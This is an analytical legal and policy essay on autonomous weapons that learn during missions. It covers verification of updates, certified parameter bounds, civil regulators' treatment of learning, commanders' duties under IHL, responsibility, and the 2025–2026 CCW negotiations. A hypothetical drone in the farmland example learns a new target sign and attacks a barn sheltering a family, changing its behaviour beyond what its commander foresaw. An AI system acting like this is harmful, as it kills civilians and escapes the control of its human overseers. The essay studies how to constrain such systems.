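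The drone could support the guarantee of 0.05% by comparing each new version with the approved one on a store of test pictures. This is fairly easy because the drone only has to check whether the two versions choose the same action, so nobody has to label the pictures. About 6,000 pictures without a single difference would give 95% confidence that the versions differ in less than 0.05% of such cases, and at 20 pictures a second the check would take five minutes. To have the same confidence in all 72 versions together, the drone would need about 14,500 pictures, which the learning software must never use for training. Because the 0.05% would then be an estimate too, confidence in the combined bound of 0.15% would fall to about 90%. The pictures come from conditions that people knew before launch, so the check cannot limit what the drone does in new conditions.

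If 100 drones in a fleet learn separately, reviewers have 100 versions to assess. If there is a guaranteed limit on how much each drone can change, the original 3,000 trials would support the bound of 0.15% for all of them under the same conditions. Without that limit, testing every drone to the original standard would take 300,000 new trials. Even then, a drone with a violation rate of 0.1% would have a 5% chance of committing no violations in its 3,000 trials, so if all 100 had that rate, about five would pass.

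### Limits on the parameters themselves

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) offers a firmer guarantee than comparing pictures. It addresses a problem that weapons reviewers face. Without a guarantee given in advance, a safety-critical model needs a complete new evaluation after every update, which is often impractical. The method calculates a region of parameter values within which every model meets a set requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on its earlier task. If an update would take the model outside this region, the method moves it to the nearest point inside.

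The simplest such region is a box, which gives each parameter its own range. If a parameter may vary from 0.35 to 0.47 and an update would set it to 0.52, the method sets it to 0.47. The guarantee does not depend on the new data or the learning algorithm, so it should hold even if an enemy chooses the data. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, returning the parameters to a certified box after every training step so that no update can violate safety in the original task.

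Reviewers could then approve a whole region of models in advance, as a legal review of a learning weapon requires. It is difficult to make the region large enough to be useful. A region that contains only the approved parameters is safe but allows no learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe finding the largest safe region as intractable, so they calculate a cautious approximation. A model that has to meet requirements for several tasks must stay where the tasks' safe regions overlap, so a separate requirement for ambulances would leave the drone less room to learn.

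They tested the method on standard problems such as handwritten digits, small photographs and hate speech, and report that it matched or beat ordinary methods of preventing forgetting. None of these problems resembles a battlefield, though the method may well become manageable for larger models. The guarantee covers performance only on data from the earlier task, not on the new task, and better computing will not change that. Even on the earlier task, there is a small chance that the guarantee fails, because the researchers estimate performance from a finite sample. If a drone flew from a forest into a desert, the method could certify that it would still recognise civilian lorries in a forest, but not that it would recognise them in the desert.

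### How civil regulators treat learning after approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the stricter approach. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA explained in *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation trade publisher Halldale, that continuous learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers are to retrain models offline and introduce each update through a controlled and documented process. Monitoring continues in service to detect problems, but the model does not change itself in response.

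EASA is cautious about models that learn in operation, but it is prepared to consider highly automated systems whose models stay fixed. Its plans, described in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), include "advanced automation" that may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In June 2026 it also published draft guidance that explores such systems and covers reinforcement learning. Its specifications are still a proposal, and EASA describes the restriction on learning as an initial boundary, so the agency may relax it later.

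The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more permissive. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can approve certain future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, explains how a manufacturer can ask for this. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials stressed that such plans are optional. If a change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol, the agency does not review the device again. Otherwise, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation.

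These plans can include changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". The agency acknowledges that such changes add complexity and suggests manufacturers set boundaries or "guardrails" for them. It recommends that a plan contain only a few changes, all specific and testable. The plan should also state how often updates will occur and whether all devices will change the same way. If devices will differ between hospitals or patients, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify the difference. A weapons reviewer would need the same information about 100 drones that learn separately.

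Manufacturers can seek FDA clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This rule helps stop a series of small changes from shifting the standard, much as measuring a drone against its approved version does.

Unlike armed forces, hospitals often learn whether a diagnosis was right, and few people try to deceive their scanners. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer, whereas a defence ministry usually reviews weapons that it wants to buy. The organisation Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic studied British and European rules on medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and less-lethal police weapons for lessons for weapons reviews. In their early findings, they supported measures including independent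 bodies to enforce compliance and a procedure that starts a new review when evidence of harm appears. Both would help with a learning weapon, although evidence of harm may be slow to arrive from a battlefield.

An armed force could write an FDA-style plan for some kinds of learning. The plan could allow a drone to raise its threshold to 0.95 or add warnings from a second civilian detector, and reviewers could test both changes before launch. It could not usefully allow the drone to learn to recognise new enemy disguises, because nobody can specify or test that change in advance. For new targets, an armed force would do better to follow EASA's approach and retrain the drone between missions.

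## What the rules on attacks require of a commander who uses such a weapon

Even if reviewers approve a drone that learns within fixed limits, a commander can break the law by launching it in the wrong place. Whether an attack is lawful depends on who is in the area that day and what the attack would achieve, and no legal review can settle those questions in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of a weapon that can tell military aircraft from civilian ones. Using it with the relevant sensors switched off where airliners might be flying would be unlawful.

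The commander has to judge all this at launch, by forecasting what the weapon will encounter and how it will respond. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac conclude that lawful use requires people to be able to foresee the weapon's effects, limit them, and trace them to those responsible. They think using a weapon is most likely unlawful if nobody can sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects.

### Distinction

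To comply with distinction, the commander must know what kinds of object the weapon will attack and how it handles uncertainty. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. It has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that slight doubt does not rule out an attack, but that an attacker must hold fire if a reasonable person would hesitate. They suggest that a commander could set the weapon's threshold for doubt before launch, and accept more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area.

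Learning can change what that setting means. Suppose that in tests, 98 of every 100 objects that scored above 0.80 were military, and the commander considers this good enough for a valley most civilians have left. If the drone then learns to give everything higher scores, perhaps only 70 of every 100 objects above 0.80 will be military, and the drone will attack with a much higher risk of error than the commander accepted.

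### Proportionality

Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that if an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and 15 people die, the attack was lawful under this rule as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. For an autonomous weapon, they propose setting a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, but the value of destroying a tank depends on whether it is heading towards the front or away from it. The limit would therefore have to be either very cautious or adjustable. They would let a weapon raise the limit by itself when it finds several tanks together. This would not count as learning if the weapon followed a rule that people had tested.

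Learning can make the commander's forecast of civilian deaths wrong. Suppose a commander expects one civilian death for every ten army lorries destroyed on an open road, and judges this not excessive. If, as in the earlier example, the weapon learns to wait until lorries park, it may kill 15 civilians for every ten lorries. Nobody has judged whether that is excessive. A fixed limit on civilian deaths helps only if the weapon can detect the people nearby.

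The law counts only expected harm, but the expectation has to be reasonable. A commander who knows that the weapon can change its tactics must therefore allow for changes that would bring it closer to civilians, even without knowing much about what it may learn.

### Precautions, including the duty to cancel

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Schmitt and Thurnher write that, for an autonomous weapon, this duty means using all its relevant sensors and perhaps first sending another aircraft to narrow down where the enemy is.

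Attackers must also choose the weapon likely to cause the least civilian harm, if it would achieve the same military result without significant extra risk to their own forces. This rule has a useful consequence for in-mission learning. If an operator can switch the learning off, the commander has a choice between a weapon that learns and a frozen one. On a short flight the frozen version will often do the job as well, with less risk of a dangerous change, and the commander must then use it. (The rule would favour learning if there were good evidence that it reduced civilian harm.)

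An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states and experts infer from this that a person must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and stop it. Others reply that this requirement would outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. The reply is convincing for a missile that flies for a few minutes towards a target a person has chosen, but less so for a drone that spends hours looking for targets.

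Even on the narrower reading, choices made before a mission partly determine what is feasible during it. A commander who could have kept a radio link open, or told the drone to report changes and wait, would struggle to argue later that cancelling the attack was impossible. Without such a report, probably nobody would notice a dangerous change until the weapon had attacked.

Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that the decision to launch generally becomes less reasonable the longer a weapon operates after people last programmed it, partly because civilians' daily routines change. If the weapon is changing too, the commander's forecast will go out of date even sooner.

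### A six-hour search for armoured vehicles

Suppose a commander sends a drone with its learning function on to search 20 square kilometres of farmland for enemy armoured vehicles. The drone can search for six hours and make at most four attacks. In tests, it wrongly attacked about one civilian vehicle in 1,000. Most of the villagers have left, but a few farms are still occupied.

In the first two hours, the drone destroys two armoured vehicles partly hidden in barns, each with track marks leading to it. In the third hour, it learns to treat track marks leading into a building as a sign of an armoured vehicle inside. In the fourth, it attacks a barn that contains a tracked digger and a family sheltering from the fighting.

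The drone has stayed within its area, its time and its number of attacks, and is still searching for armoured vehicles. The commander knew those limits, the test results, the reports about the farms and the fact that the drone could learn. The commander did not know about the new sign and could hardly have predicted it. But it was foreseeable that a drone searching for armour would learn indirect signs, and that farm machinery would leave some of the same ones. Launching it over occupied farms with the learning function on was unreasonable if, according to its manual, it could learn new signs of a target, but may have been reasonable if, according to the manual, learning affected only its aim.

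It is also unclear whether the strike on the barn was part of the attack the commander had approved. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that nobody has settled when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins and ends. If a user changes the weapon's target profile during the mission, this may start a new attack, which would presumably need a new legal assessment. In the example, the drone changed the profile itself. If that started a new attack, nobody made the assessment. If the original attack was still under way, the commander's assessment at launch had to cover signs the drone had not yet learned, which was possible only if something limited what the drone could learn.

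The table shows how different limits would have worked.

| Limit | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Smaller area | Protects the family only if it excludes their farm |
| Shorter mission | Three hours would have been short enough here, but the drone might have learned the sign sooner |
| Fewer attacks | Two would have prevented the strike, but only because the drone had already used both |
| Approved model must also recognise the target | Prevents the strike if the approved model sees only a barn |
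| Drone reports a new sign and waits for approval | Prevents the strike if the link works and a person recognises the problem |

Limits on area and time could be enough over open sea or empty desert. On farmland where people still live, the commander also needs to limit what the drone can add to its targets through learning. The last option in the table gives up in-mission learning, because a person approves any change before the drone uses it.

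### Three views of the law

The Dutch advisory bodies AIV and CAVV take the strictest view, concluding that existing law already rules out fully autonomous weapons that "self-learn rules" and attack without any human involvement or possibility of intervention. Their best argument is that a person must consciously decide to use a particular weapon in a particular situation, with a specific effect in mind, and must balance humanity against military necessity. If the weapon changes its own rules, that person may be unable to know what effect to expect.

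However, AIV and CAVV's conclusion depends more on the lack of human control than on learning. Elsewhere in the same advice, they describe the unlawful weapons as using machine learning to "interpret rules", which a model that no longer learns could also do. They would object to a weapon with no human control even if it never learned. They also accept semi-autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, and do not say that learning alone would make these unlawful. The main reply, from Schmitt and Thurnher, is that a weapon does not need to make legal judgements itself, because people make them when they program and launch it. This is a good answer for a weapon that stays as programmed, but a weaker one for a weapon that can replace the settings those people relied on.

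Another view is that lawfulness depends on the context and the limits placed on the weapon. The ICRC argues that existing law prohibits some autonomous weapons altogether and strictly constrains others. It says the danger of striking the wrong person or object depends on how reliable and predictable the weapon is in the specific circumstances, and may grow as the surroundings become more complex. The ICRC (2026) also wants new binding rules. The strength of this approach is that the same weapon can be lawful at sea and unlawful in a town. But the usual limits on targets, area and duration did not save the family in the barn. States have also said little about how long an assessment made at launch remains valid.

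Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the existing rules are enough because the law already forbids careless launches and the use of a more harmful weapon where a less harmful one would do. It requires reasonable conduct, not perfection, whether a person or a machine is involved. They add that a complete ban could endanger civilians by denying commanders a weapon that might distinguish targets better than the alternatives. The main reply is that words such as "feasible" and "reasonable" give a commander little guidance before a launch, especially with a weapon whose later behaviour nobody has tested. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013, when, by their account, no fully autonomous weapon had moved past the design stage.

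These positions differ more on autonomy in general than on in-mission learning. Some states and experts think the law covers only a weapon's effects, while others think it also requires human judgement, but Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac find that both groups expect users to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects. The view based on context and limits seems the best of the three, provided the limits cover what the weapon may learn as well as where and for how long it operates. Existing law can deal with a learning weapon that has such limits, but launching one without them among civilians would be very hard to justify.

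### The state's responsibility

States are responsible for violations committed by their armed forces. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI does not change this, because a commander still has to authorise the use of the weapon. In Pacholska's view, the harder problem, which predates AI, is that the law is unclear about how to treat mistaken attacks on civilians. A court could therefore accept that the state was responsible for the drone's conduct and still have to decide whether the mistake at the barn broke the law.

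The state might plead force majeure, arguing that the drone's change was an unforeseen event beyond its control. According to the rules that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote, this defence fails if the state caused the situation or had assumed the risk of it. A state that chose a weapon because it could change in unplanned ways would struggle to deny that it had assumed that risk.

A state can also be at fault before anybody launches the weapon. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Dutch advisers, notes that states must ensure respect for the law when they develop or buy a weapon, and that they can breach this duty without causing damage. For example, a ministry that bought the drone without checking what it could learn might be responsible even if the drone never attacked a barn.

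Pacholska proposes that if states ever field lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, the law should treat those weapons much like organs of the state, so that the state answers for what they do. States already answer for soldiers who exceed their orders, so this would cover a weapon that went beyond its mission. The proposal would not cover the drone in the example, which stayed within its limits. AIV and CAVV suggest considering strict liability, under which a state would pay for damage from technical defects and design flaws even if it had been careful. This would require a new treaty, which could help the family's relatives if it counted harmful learning as a defect.

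### The commander and the developer

Criminal liability is harder to establish because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a serious violation. Under Additional Protocol I, the accused must have acted "wilfully". The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. Few commanders who launch a learning drone will want it to kill civilians, so liability will usually depend on whether recklessness is enough, meaning that the commander saw the risk to civilians and accepted it. AIV and CAVV think it arguable that international criminal law already covers recklessness, but states disagree. Negligence, where the commander should have seen the risk but did not, is not enough under international criminal law, though it can be under some national laws.

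Three commanders could launch the same drone over the farms with different legal results. The first would be reckless if they knew that the drone could learn new signs and that families were still there, and accepted the risk. The second, who never read the warning in the manual, would probably face military discipline or a national charge, not an international one. The third, who had been falsely assured that learning affected only the drone's aim and had no reason to doubt it, may have done nothing wrong.

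Another rule, command responsibility, makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. It applies to a superior who lets an operator use the drone unlawfully, but the drone itself does not count as a subordinate, since only people can commit war crimes under the Rome Statute.

Careless commanders may also escape prosecution because of how the treaties define war crimes. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac expect civilian deaths from autonomous weapons to result more often from poor precautions than from deliberate attacks. IHL treaties provide no clear basis for treating a failure to take precautions as a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, such a failure can be part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, but prosecutors would still have to prove the mental element.

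A developer who deliberately programmed a weapon to attack civilians could be criminally liable. Opinions differ on other cases. AIV and CAVV would also allow for liability if the developer had been reckless, though they consider it hard to establish in practice. Schmitt and Thurnher would hold designers liable only if they designed the weapon specifically to commit a war crime. Boutin thinks that prosecuting developers for anything short of intentional wrongdoing would probably make them scapegoats, because they work far from the battlefield and long before the attack. Boutin prefers civil liability under national law. That seems right for most design errors, but a developer who knew that a drone could learn new targets and told the buyer that it could not would have done something worse than make a design error.

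### Whether learning leaves nobody responsible

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a "responsibility gap". Pacholska cites an early version, a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn. Applied to a weapon, the argument is that the developer did not write the harmful rule, the commander did not know about it and the weapon cannot be guilty. AIV and CAVV accept that it is quite possible that no individual will be legally liable when everyone has done their job properly.

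This argument considers only who chose the harmful rule and overlooks the earlier decision to launch. Boutin reports the view that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable autonomous weapon may be responsible for its violations if deploying it was reckless in the circumstances. AIV and CAVV say much the same about weapons whose effects a commander cannot reasonably predict. Similarly, a driver who knows that a car's brakes sometimes fail is at fault for driving it through a crowded street, even without knowing when they will fail.

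Focusing on the decision to launch also makes the case easier to prove. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac recommend keeping records of who decided what and fitting the weapon with a recorder for its sensor data and decisions. Even if the recorder is destroyed, investigators can establish what the commander knew about the weapon's learning, which limits were in place and who was living in the area.

A commander who uses a weapon knowing that it can change commits a crime only if he or she also recognised a serious risk to civilians and accepted it. A drone that could learn only to steer better, or one that searched an empty sea, would not pose such a risk. A commander who relied on an honest but mistaken review may be blameless, and so may the reviewers if they tested the weapon as well as anyone could. If both are blameless, the claim that nobody is responsible is correct under criminal law, and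 the victims would have to seek compensation from the state.

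## What states have agreed about weapons that modify their own missions

Under existing law, commanders must judge for themselves what is "reasonable" when a weapon may change after launch. A specific rule could settle part of that in advance, for example by requiring that the weapon cannot alter its own limits. States have discussed such a rule in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in September 2026 they agreed on a text that apparently contains one. But the text is not a treaty, and the wording of the rule changed several times during the talks.

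States adopted the CCW in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none deals with autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a campaigner blames "years of stalemate" largely on states that used this rule to prevent progress. But any measure that does pass has the agreement of the states most likely to build autonomous weapons.

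In 2023 the parties to the CCW gave its Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them, the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", according to transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This meant writing paragraphs that a treaty or a non-binding declaration might later use. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

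### The clause in the December 2025 draft

The CCW GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 listed measures that states should take to ensure human judgement and control. One was to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The measure expressly covered changes made by "real-time machine learning". No other part of the draft dealt as directly with in-mission learning. The group had accepted the draft only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

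The clause depends most on the term "mission parameters", which the draft does not define. The term probably refers to the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements mentioned in the preceding measure. If so, the clause would stop a drone from adding fuel lorries to its target list or extending its patrol area. It would not have stopped the drone that attacked a barn with a family inside, because that drone stayed within all its limits and only learned a new sign of an armoured vehicle.

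On a broader reading, a target type includes everything the weapon will treat as an example of that type, so changing what the weapon recognises also changes the mission parameters. The reference to machine learning supports this reading, since learning is much more likely to change what a drone recognises than to change the size of its patrol area. But a state that wanted more freedom could choose the narrower reading, which the draft does not clearly rule out.

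"Cannot" means that the weapon must be unable to change the limits. The designer would have to keep them where the learning process cannot alter them, as in bounded learning. Instructing the learning software to respect them would not be enough. The words "by the system" also cover changes that an enemy provokes with decoys, since the weapon still makes those changes itself.

"Significantly" could refer to the size of a change or to its consequences. Adding 0.2 square kilometres to a patrol area of 20 enlarges it by only 1%, but matters a great deal if the extra strip contains a school. Extending a six-hour mission by an hour, or 17%, may not matter at all over an empty sea. The draft also leaves unclear whether to judge a series of small changes together.

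The phrase "without human intervention" is just as open to interpretation. A person who studies a proposed change and approves it has clearly intervened. An operator who lets a 30-second chance to object pass may or may not have. If a commander intervenes merely by switching on the learning function before launch, the clause prohibits almost nothing.

The word "including" comes before "real-time machine learning", so the phrase is only an example. The clause would therefore also cover a language-model agent that rewrote its own instructions while its model's weights stayed fixed. A state could not avoid the clause by arguing that a drone that retrains once an hour is not learning in real time.

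Finally, the list of measures begins with the words "States should". In diplomatic texts "should" normally expresses a recommendation, while "shall", "must" and "it is prohibited" express obligations. Even if states had put this clause into a treaty, a state could have ignored it without breaking the treaty, as long as it ensured human control in some other way. (Another paragraph required states to take the measures into account when designing, developing and using these weapons, so they would at least have had to consider the clause.)

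### The ban on unforeseeable effects and the review of modifications

The December draft also prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Although this ban does not mention learning, it applies to some cases that the clause on mission parameters may miss. For example, a commander who launches a drone over occupied farms, knowing that it can learn new signs of a target, cannot anticipate which buildings it will attack.

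The word "and" can be read in two ways. If people must be able to both anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, the drone is banned, because a cap of four attacks limits its effects but does not let anyone anticipate them. If the ban applies only when people can neither anticipate nor limit the effects, the cap would be enough to make the drone lawful. The first reading is more natural and fits better with the existing duties to foresee and minimise civilian harm.

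A third clause recommended that states review modifications with "a significant impact" on a weapon's anticipated effects or on how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The clause did not specify who makes the modification, so it could cover changes the weapon makes to itself. The table applies the three clauses to four changes a weapon could make through learning.

| Learned change | Clause on mission parameters | Review of modifications | Ban on unforeseeable effects |
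|---|---|---|---|
| Better aim at the same vehicles | Does not apply | Only if the effects change significantly | Probably does not apply |
| A new sign of an armoured vehicle | Applies only on the broader reading | Applies | Applies if the commander cannot foresee what the drone will attack |
| Fuel lorries added to the target list | Applies | Applies | Applies if the drone could add any kind of target |
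| Patrol area extended over a village | Applies | Applies if the expected harm changes | Applies if nothing fixes the boundary |

The review clause deals best with changes in recognition, but a review is unlikely to happen before a drone that has lost contact attacks again. The ban could prevent the launch altogether and was the only one of the three clauses with mandatory wording.

The United States objected to the ban. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, its delegate called the language unclear, argued that it duplicated the general duty to follow IHL, and opposed "creating a new prohibition". The words "as required by IHL" suggest that the ban adds little new law. It would still help a commander by identifying what to find out before launching a weapon that learns.

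Delegates also disagreed about the review clause. Russia wanted to delete it, arguing that the ordinary duty to review weapons already covered modifications. Pakistan argued that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep a threshold of substantial impact, so that minor changes would not automatically lead to a review.

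The United States proposed either deleting the clause or limiting it to changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". This wording suits a learning weapon because it depends on the legal effect of a change, regardless of which part of the software changed. If a drone begins to treat track marks as a sign of armour, using it near farms becomes much harder to justify, so the change would need a review.

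### From the draft to the report of 4 September

By 1 September 2026 the clause on mission parameters had become paragraph 38C, with different wording. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's debate, the delegate of the United Arab Emirates described it as preventing substantial modification of the parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Israel's delegate quoted nearly the same words. Neither mentioned machine learning, so the chair had probably removed the phrase. (Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, so they are not reliable for exact wording.)

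The clause mentioned machine learning only as an example, so deleting the mention would not exempt learning from the clause. But it would remove the best argument that "mission parameters" includes what a weapon recognises as a target. Requiring that a human "executed or authorized" the change improved on "human intervention", because an operator who fails to object within 30 seconds has not obviously authorised it.

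The new wording still did not specify who must authorise a change, or when. Belgium's delegate worried that an employee of the manufacturer could approve a new mission proposed by the weapon, and asked for the words "a human operating the system". That wording would exclude such an employee, but an operator could still approve all future changes at launch.

Israel wanted to remove the requirement for human authorisation and prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL. Its delegate argued that lawful updates may take place within limits set in advance, without a person being involved at the time. That is a fair description of bounded learning, but Israel's version would be much harder to apply during a mission than a requirement for authorisation. Anyone with the records can check whether a person approved a change, but it may only become clear that a change was unlawful after it leads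 to an unlawful attack.

The delegates also disputed how binding the list of measures should be. Israel regarded the measures as practical tools for particular circumstances, and Australia could not accept wording that required them in every case. Belgium and Pakistan wanted them to be mandatory, and the ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary, although the details would vary. The chair proposed opening wording that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, as Norway's delegate observed with approval. This helped keep the clause in the text but left it unclear whether states had to comply.

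On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft in which the clause was paragraph 37D. According to the United Nations transcript, he had replaced "substantially" with "material" because the older word had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". The same objection applies to "significantly" in the December draft. Lawyers usually call a change material if it could affect a decision or a result, so the 1% extension over a school would be material. But the chair described the changes to this paragraph as mainly stylistic, so they are weak evidence that states wanted a different test.

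The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The clause on mission parameters is apparently paragraph 36D, the number Turkey's delegate used when discussing them earlier that day. Delegates then resumed negotiations until the evening, so the wording may have changed again. States probably agreed on a measure against material changes to mission parameters that no human has made or authorised. The phrase "real-time machine learning" comes from the December draft, and there is no good evidence that it is in the final report.

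According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate understood the paragraph to allow a weapon to act autonomously, for example to protect itself or to navigate, as long as it stays within limits a person has already approved. This is hardly controversial for navigation, since a drone that flies around an air-defence battery within its permitted area has not changed its mission. Self-protection is more difficult. If a commander authorises a drone to defend itself, and it learns that the best defence is to attack jammers, Turkey could argue that the drone is still within its approved limits. Turkey's reading does not bind other states, but a government that shared it could accept the paragraph and still allow a good deal of learning.

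The chair also recorded the group's understanding that the definition of the weapons covered depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is covered if it chooses its own targets within a category, such as armoured vehicles. Under the definition, this is different from attacking a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular enemy formation. But if a weapon sent against that formation could learn to attack similar vehicles elsewhere, it would seem to be covered too, because the definition emphasises capability.

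The group made larger cuts elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the final version no longer mentions design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Removing "design" matters for weapons that learn because a commander in the field cannot add limits the engineers left out.

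### Predictability and the positions of the main states

Pakistan had made the best case for keeping the deleted terms, arguing on 2 September that people can judge a weapon's anticipated effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and can investigate an attack only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did. Russia had objected earlier in the same meeting that it was still unclear what these concepts meant and how states would apply them. Turkey accepted the aim but wanted to restore the word "adequately" before "predictable", because "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems".

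Turkey was right about absolute predictability, but its point justified qualifying the standard, and the group deleted the standard entirely. Part of the idea survived. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the report later in September, he listed a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. This would go further than the clause on mission parameters, because it would cover a drone whose way of identifying targets changed unpredictably while its formal limits stayed the same. It could also prohibit a frozen model that behaved erratically, while a weapon that learned within tested limits could still be lawful. Deciding how much unpredictability to allow is difficult.

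The ICRC's working paper (2026) also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a barn becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose. A drone under this rule would have fewer chances to learn that an ordinary building had become a target.

China's 2022 working paper mentions learning more explicitly than the ICRC does but would prohibit far less, because it would ban only weapons with all five of its listed characteristics, one of which is learning "beyond human expectations". Under the Geneva clause, the test is whether a human authorised the change. If engineers expected a drone to add new targets but nobody authorised it, the drone would fail the Geneva test but not China's. Authorisation is the better test because people can record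 it, while expectations are easy to revise after an accident.

On 1 September, China's delegate also raised a concern that the clause might require constant human control and prevent any change to the parameters after activation. This seems to misread the wording then under discussion, which allowed changes that a human authorised. China also proposed removing duration, area and scale from the list of possible limits, leaving only the types of targets. For a weapon that learns, this would remove the limits that are easiest to enforce, since a runtime monitor can check the time and the weapon's location much more reliably than it can recognise a target.

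Russia opposes new restrictions in principle. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully applies, that there are no convincing arguments for further prohibitions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Under that approach, one state could require a person to approve every learned change, while another could treat the decision to launch as sufficient human control.

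The United States was more willing to propose alternatives. In March it rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In September its delegate called the clause on mission parameters "problematic from both a practical and legal perspective". The delegation said three measures were always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible.

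Cancelling an attack helps only if someone notices the problem in time. If a weapon has changed how it recognises targets, the operator may see nothing unusual until the weapon strikes. The American proposals would therefore be useful against a weapon that malfunctions visibly, but less so against one that has learned to misidentify targets and otherwise behaves normally.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

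The expert group had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its text and decide how the work should continue. Many governments wanted to go straight to treaty negotiations. Varella reports that more than 70 states had expressed support for negotiations by the end of the March session. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

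The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Most states supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

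The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the group must for the first time produce an instrument and not just elements of one, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can still block them in 2028.

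A majority of states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where its consensus rule would not apply. Such a treaty could have a much stronger clause on learning, but it would bind only the states that joined, and those most interested in autonomous weapons might well stay out. Russia has said that discussing these weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

### What binds states now

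No treaty specifically prohibits a weapon from changing its own mission parameters or requires a person to approve each change. States still have to follow the existing rules on attacks and, if they are parties to Additional Protocol I, review new weapons. These rules can make it unlawful to launch a particular learning weapon in a particular place, but a state could comply with them and still let a weapon learn during a mission.

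The September report does not add to these obligations. During the talks, Portugal's delegate said that the group was not negotiating a treaty, and France's delegate said that the text was not one. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, went further on 4 September, declaring that the word "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting those duties as customary law. Other states may see more legal significance in the report, but Turkey's declaration would make it difficult to cite the consensus as proof of a new customary rule.

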